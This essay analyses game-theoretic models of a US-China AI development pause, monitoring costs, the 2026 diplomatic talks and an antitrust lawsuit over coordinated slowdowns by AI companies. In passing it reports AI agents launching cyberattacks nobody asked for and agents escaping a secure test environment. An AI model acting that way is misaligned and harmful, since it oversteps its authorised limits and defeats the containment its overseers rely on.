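Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months but research capacity only every year, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. A follower that waits a year before cheating can therefore do its own research twice as fast. That halves u to 1.95 and cuts T to about 8.2 months, although the leader's visible advantage has not changed. In the full model, where AI also speeds up AI research, the window falls from 12 months to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two.

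A shorter window requires better monitoring. Gan gives each country 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances alone and goes unanswered, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If the rival catches a secret advance in time, it resumes its own programme and both end up with 1.0. Let π be the chance of that. Cheating does not pay if

$$2.5 \geq 1.0\,\pi + 3.2\,(1-\pi)$$

so π has to be at least 32 percent. If monitoring would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, this requires m to be at least 0.383 divided by the window in months. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains when both pause instead of racing. The requirement and the budget meet when the window is 6.89 months.

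| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring rate needed (m) | Value of the pause after monitoring costs (racing = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which cooperation is no longer worthwhile. This date depends heavily on assumed inputs. Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and took the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from an AI Futures Project scenario.

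| Change to the example | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader takes two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55 percent of control after a race, not 50 | Month 10.8 |
| Both commit to equal safety research | Month 25.5 |
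| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |

The pause in the example lasts 36 months. In the second row, month 31.8 is the point from which too little of the pause remains for a cheat to catch up before development resumes anyway. It is not the point at which cooperation breaks down.

The last row suggests that restraint is hardest between near equals. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement to begin at the assumed cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin.

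The countries in Gan's model agree on the monitoring and pay for it. Governments without a treaty would have to rely on their own intelligence services. If these services took 24 months on average to discover a secret programme, then by the same formula governments could deter cheating only while the window was longer than about 9.2 months, or until roughly month 10. The services would also make mistakes, which Gan leaves out. If honest work set off a false alarm in 2 percent of months, and every alarm ended the pause, about 30 percent of honest pauses would fail within 18 months. Governments would therefore also face Downs and Rocke's question of how much doubt to tolerate, and would have less time to settle it.

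Besides being visible, a tacit limit on new data centres would keep the response window in this model from shrinking further if it stopped the growth of computing power. It would therefore do more to preserve a pause than a promise about training that left both sides free to stockpile chips.

The leader could also pause first and see whether the follower did the same. In the main example, it could pause for almost 12 months without losing first place. If safety research continues during such a pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 percent, provided the first country to finish then removes the danger from the other's AI. If it cannot, the chance falls only from 99 to 94 percent.

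### When fear weakens the threat to resume

Roussel and colleagues find that greater fear of catastrophe makes restraint easier, but in Gan's model it can make restraint harder to enforce. The leader deters cheating by threatening to resume development. If a race is dangerous enough, the leader would rather not resume even after catching its rival cheating. The rival knows this, so the threat does not deter it. Roussel and colleagues use the term "subversion" for this problem, in which a careful leader leaves development to a less careful laggard.

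The payoffs in the main example imply a 40 percent chance that a race ends in catastrophe. When Gan uses the 80 percent that the scenario itself implies, the threat is not credible for the first 6.1 months. After that, enough safety research has accumulated to make a race survivable, and cooperation is possible until month 10.4. The two accounts agree again if the follower is just as afraid, because it would then not want to cheat and the leader would not need a threat.

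Overtaking a paused leader may also not be worth much. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader resumes on schedule at month 36 and still reaches the most advanced stage first, at month 39.6. The calculated dates therefore matter only if a country could use a temporary lead for something important, such as a cyberattack or a new weapon, before losing it.

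### What the two governments did in 2026

Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the first two meetings together produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks. The details emerged around the September summit.

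On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters that the United States had proposed to China that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports. China's commerce ministry counted the related trade talks as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic consultations.

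After the summit, both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) put the next round in November. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), which reported no major breakthrough.

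Bessent described the plan for November in a speech on the 10th. The two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and warn each other directly of serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

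The main result Bessent reported from Shenzhen was an understanding between Trump and Xi that a human should be involved in any decision to begin a major military operation. In his account, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he does not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue. It is unclear whether the November round took place or whether the incident channel is working. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

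| Step | Talk or observable restraint? |
|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Talk |
| Channel for AI incidents | Talk, which helps only if a government chooses to report |
| Memorandum on military crises | Talk |
| Human involvement in military decisions | A promise about use, which outsiders can hardly check |
| New American chip controls, November | Observable, but intended to slow the rival |

None of these steps required either country to develop AI more slowly. The most visible action was an uncooperative one by the United States, which in the week of the Shenzhen summit tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said China was ordering few of the less advanced chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own.

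Chip controls could make restraint easier to sustain if the two governments ever agreed on it. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, which gives the leader longer to respond. But China has little reason to accept a pause that would keep it behind, and Germany refused Churchill's proposed naval holiday partly for that reason. The table above also shows that a follower is harder to deter if it expects to have less than half of the control after a race.

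The talks could still be useful, because a warning that an accident was not an attack might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and a government has a reason to send one honestly. The channel would do more for mutual restraint if the two sides also used it to share evidence of suspected secret development, since a suspicion cannot deter a rival that does not know about it, but public descriptions of the channel mention only incidents.

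Public statements do not show whether either government would prefer mutual restraint to racing. Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*), and Trump has argued that slowing down would help China catch up. A state in a prisoner's dilemma could say both things, because it too fears holding back alone. But in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that would constrain AI (EconoTimes 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). Such rules could bind China as well, so his opposition fits deadlock better, though it would also fit a government holding out for better terms, as Dulles did in 1955.

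Xi has repeatedly called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed in October that the two countries discuss common rules. These calls are weak evidence of what China wants, because a country that is behind gains if the leading country slows down, whether or not it intends to slow down itself. If China paused construction of its largest data centres, that would be much stronger evidence, and American satellites could detect it.

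## Whether AI companies can slow down together without an agreement

Two governments that want to limit AI can sign a treaty, but companies may not have that choice. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, a deal between competitors to improve their products more slowly could break competition law, even if it was meant for safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. A joint slowdown in AI might therefore have to come from what each company does on its own and says in public.

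### How the law separates agreement from parallel conduct

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American competition law of 1890, forbids contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, but it does not apply to a company acting alone. If one developer delays a model because it has doubts about its safety, and a second then delays its own because it no longer has to hurry, lawyers call this parallel conduct. The Supreme Court held in 1954 that parallel conduct is not in itself an agreement, and in 2007 that plaintiffs cannot proceed on it alone. They also need facts that point to an agreement, such as messages between the companies or a step that would make sense for one company only if the others took it too.

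But rivals can agree without meeting. In 1934 the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight as addressees, and asked each to impose the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed the letter with each other. The Supreme Court still found a conspiracy, because each distributor knew that the plan called for joint action and went along with it.

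A public offer can cause legal trouble even if nobody accepts it. In 2004 the head of Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, told stock analysts that the company would stop undercutting its only rival, watch the response, and return to the price war if the rival did not follow. The Federal Trade Commission charged Valassis with inviting collusion, and the company settled in 2006.

Valassis had announced a trigger strategy, the kind of plan that Downs and Rocke borrowed from the study of cartels. Tacit bargaining works best when each side knows the limit, the condition and the response, but a company that spells these out to a competitor comes close to proposing an illegal agreement. A company is safer announcing only what it will do itself, for its own reasons, but then its rivals learn less about what they would gain by following.

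A safety motive is not a general defence under US antitrust law. An American engineers' society once banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

### What the companies said in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) were that AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose to halt training.

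Anthropic immediately committed to one part of the plan, giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee. The part about speed was conditional. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government support for legal reasons. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes his request that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

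Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably on the same day. Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, dates that remark two days after the essay. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

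These statements were weak cooperative gestures. In the reported versions, no company named a rate of progress, a date, or how much it would slow down if the others did. Anthropic's firm commitment concerned inspection, which would help rivals check a slowdown but is not itself a slowdown. Legal caution may explain some of the vagueness, but a company that wanted credit for restraint without slowing down would have been just as vague.

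President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Those terms did not include a commitment to slow down.

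### The lawsuit and the waiver

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want triple damages and an order to stop it. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite no leaked documents, but they do use the request for a waiver as evidence, since a company that asks for permission presumably knows that it may need it.

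The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several leading developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. The statement helps the plaintiffs because, if no company would slow down alone, a slowdown by all four is hard to explain as four separate decisions. Amodei's essay also helps them against Anthropic, since it recommends coordinated pacing partly because no developer would have to sacrifice its commercial advantage.

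The case is weakest on what the companies allegedly agreed to. Approving of an essay does not mean accepting a limit, and several weeks of joint work could have been about safety tests. By early December, no news outlet appeared to have reported a ruling.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but thought guidance from the competition agencies would be useful, and they mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. Several thought courts could handle genuine safety cooperation under the "rule of reason", under which they judge an agreement by its effects on competition. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another,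 citing the engineers' case, doubted that agencies may weigh safety against lost competition.

Other specialists were sceptical of an exemption. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The companies may also have wanted more than Amodei's narrow waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

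Altman was probably right that companies can begin much safety work without a waiver, if that work consists of shared tests or information about dangerous faults. A joint promise to train or release models more slowly is much closer to what the carmakers did, and Amodei had better reason to want legal protection for that.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' published safety frameworks could be a lawful way to signal restraint, because each company writes its own. But Brundage noted in 2025 that the best-known clauses about competitors allowed a company to do less.

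- OpenAI's framework of April 2025 said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.
- Anthropic's policy at that time said that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous level of capability, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Its reasoning was that it would then be adding little to the total risk.
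- Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses permitted weaker safeguards in response to a rival's weaker safeguards. Google DeepMind's clause could lead to weaker or stronger safeguards, but the company did not promise anything in return for restraint. None of the three clauses deters much, because a developer that has already released a dangerous system loses little when its competitors become less careful. If OpenAI and Anthropic each stayed more protective than the rival it was responding to, neither could start a decline, but a careless third company could lead both to weaken their safeguards. A careless company is more likely when there are more companies. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of being careless, the chance that at least one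 is rises from 19 percent with two companies to 47 percent with six.

Companies have also made other kinds of conditional promise. OpenAI's 2018 charter said that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. This promise offers restraint in return for good behaviour, but OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This resembles the leader's pause in Roussel and colleagues' model, where a company that is well ahead has enough of a lead to wait. Rivals cannot easily tell whether Anthropic's condition has been met, because it depends on what Anthropic believes.

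### What competitors can see

Model releases are public, and large computing contracts usually become public, but training runs and the use of unreleased models inside a company are mostly hidden. Rivals therefore can't reliably tell whether a company is slowing down.

| What a rival sees | Why it looks like cheating or restraint | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A new model with much higher test scores | The company has sped up | It finished training earlier, or found a better method |
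| A large computing contract | The company plans a bigger training run | It has more customers to serve |
| A long gap between releases | The company is holding back | It is using the model internally |
| An announced pause in training | The company is holding back | Something went wrong |

The last row has a recent example. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had escaped from a secure test environment. A competitor that mistook the pause for a cooperative gesture and slowed down in return might have felt cheated when training resumed.

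Internal use matters most for the danger that worries Amodei, because companies use AI internally to help build better AI. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a legal speed limit on this process, and Anthropic took a small step towards one on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

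Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this wait hopelessly inadequate. If reaching the most dangerous level takes six more generations of models, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the waits add up to only 84 days. As with other small gestures, Anthropic loses little if nobody follows, but rivals can easily miss the wait, especially since it takes place entirely inside the company. They would have to rely on Anthropic's word or on its evaluators.

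### Why more companies make punishment weaker

If one company breaks a tacit limit, the others can punish it by returning to full speed. But doing so also harms every company that kept to the limit, so each may prefer to leave the punishing to the others. A larger group has two further problems, which a simple example can show.

Suppose n equally strong companies share a market equally while they all hold back. A company that secretly speeds up takes the whole market until the others notice, and after that the race leaves nobody with a profit. If the others need k months to notice, and δ is the monthly discount factor, holding back pays when

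$$\delta^{k} \geq 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

The table uses a δ of 0.97. The last column is a separate calculation, in which each honest company has a 2 percent chance every month of wrongly appearing to cheat.

| Number of companies | Longest delay in noticing that still deters cheating | Chance of a year without a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 months | 62% |
| 4 | 9 months | 38% |
| 6 | 6 months | 23% |

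A bigger group therefore has to detect cheating sooner, even though it has more honest companies that it could wrongly suspect. Waiting for stronger evidence would reduce false alarms, but it would also delay detection. The example exaggerates the temptation to cheat, because customers do not all switch at once. It also leaves out developers that never joined the group, including the Chinese ones. Any of these developers could win customers from every company that slowed down.

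### Whether disclosure could outweigh commercial pressure

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Competitors can compare a company's behaviour with its published framework. Incident reports can reveal work that a company would rather hide, but they are not public, so they do little to help one company judge another.

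Embedded evaluators could fill part of this gap because they can see training and internal use, and Anthropic has begun to work with them. The evaluators would help a tacit slowdown most if they published whether each company had kept its own commitments. If they passed private plans from one company to another, a court might treat them as the channel for an illegal agreement.

The political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that this would be enough. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are backed by the threat of serious government penalties. An evaluator can publicly report that a company broke its promise, but the company may decide that breaking it is worth the embarrassment.

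Commercial pressure makes that decision more likely. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that companies racing for customers and investors cannot be trusted to restrain themselves, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A limit that kept the companies in their current positions would benefit the leader most, as Churchill's naval holiday would have benefited Britain. This gives Amodei's competitors a reason to suspect that he was insincere, though it does not show that he was.

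Amodei replies that the market can also reward caution. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. This form of reciprocity needs no agreement between competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some recruits name a practice to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that a company that stays ahead to set an example pushes the others to race as well as to copy its precautions.

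Recruits and customers can reward a company for letting evaluators in or publishing its tests, because these steps are visible and take little time. Holding a strong model back for months is a much larger sacrifice, and a competitor could use those months to win the same recruits and customers.
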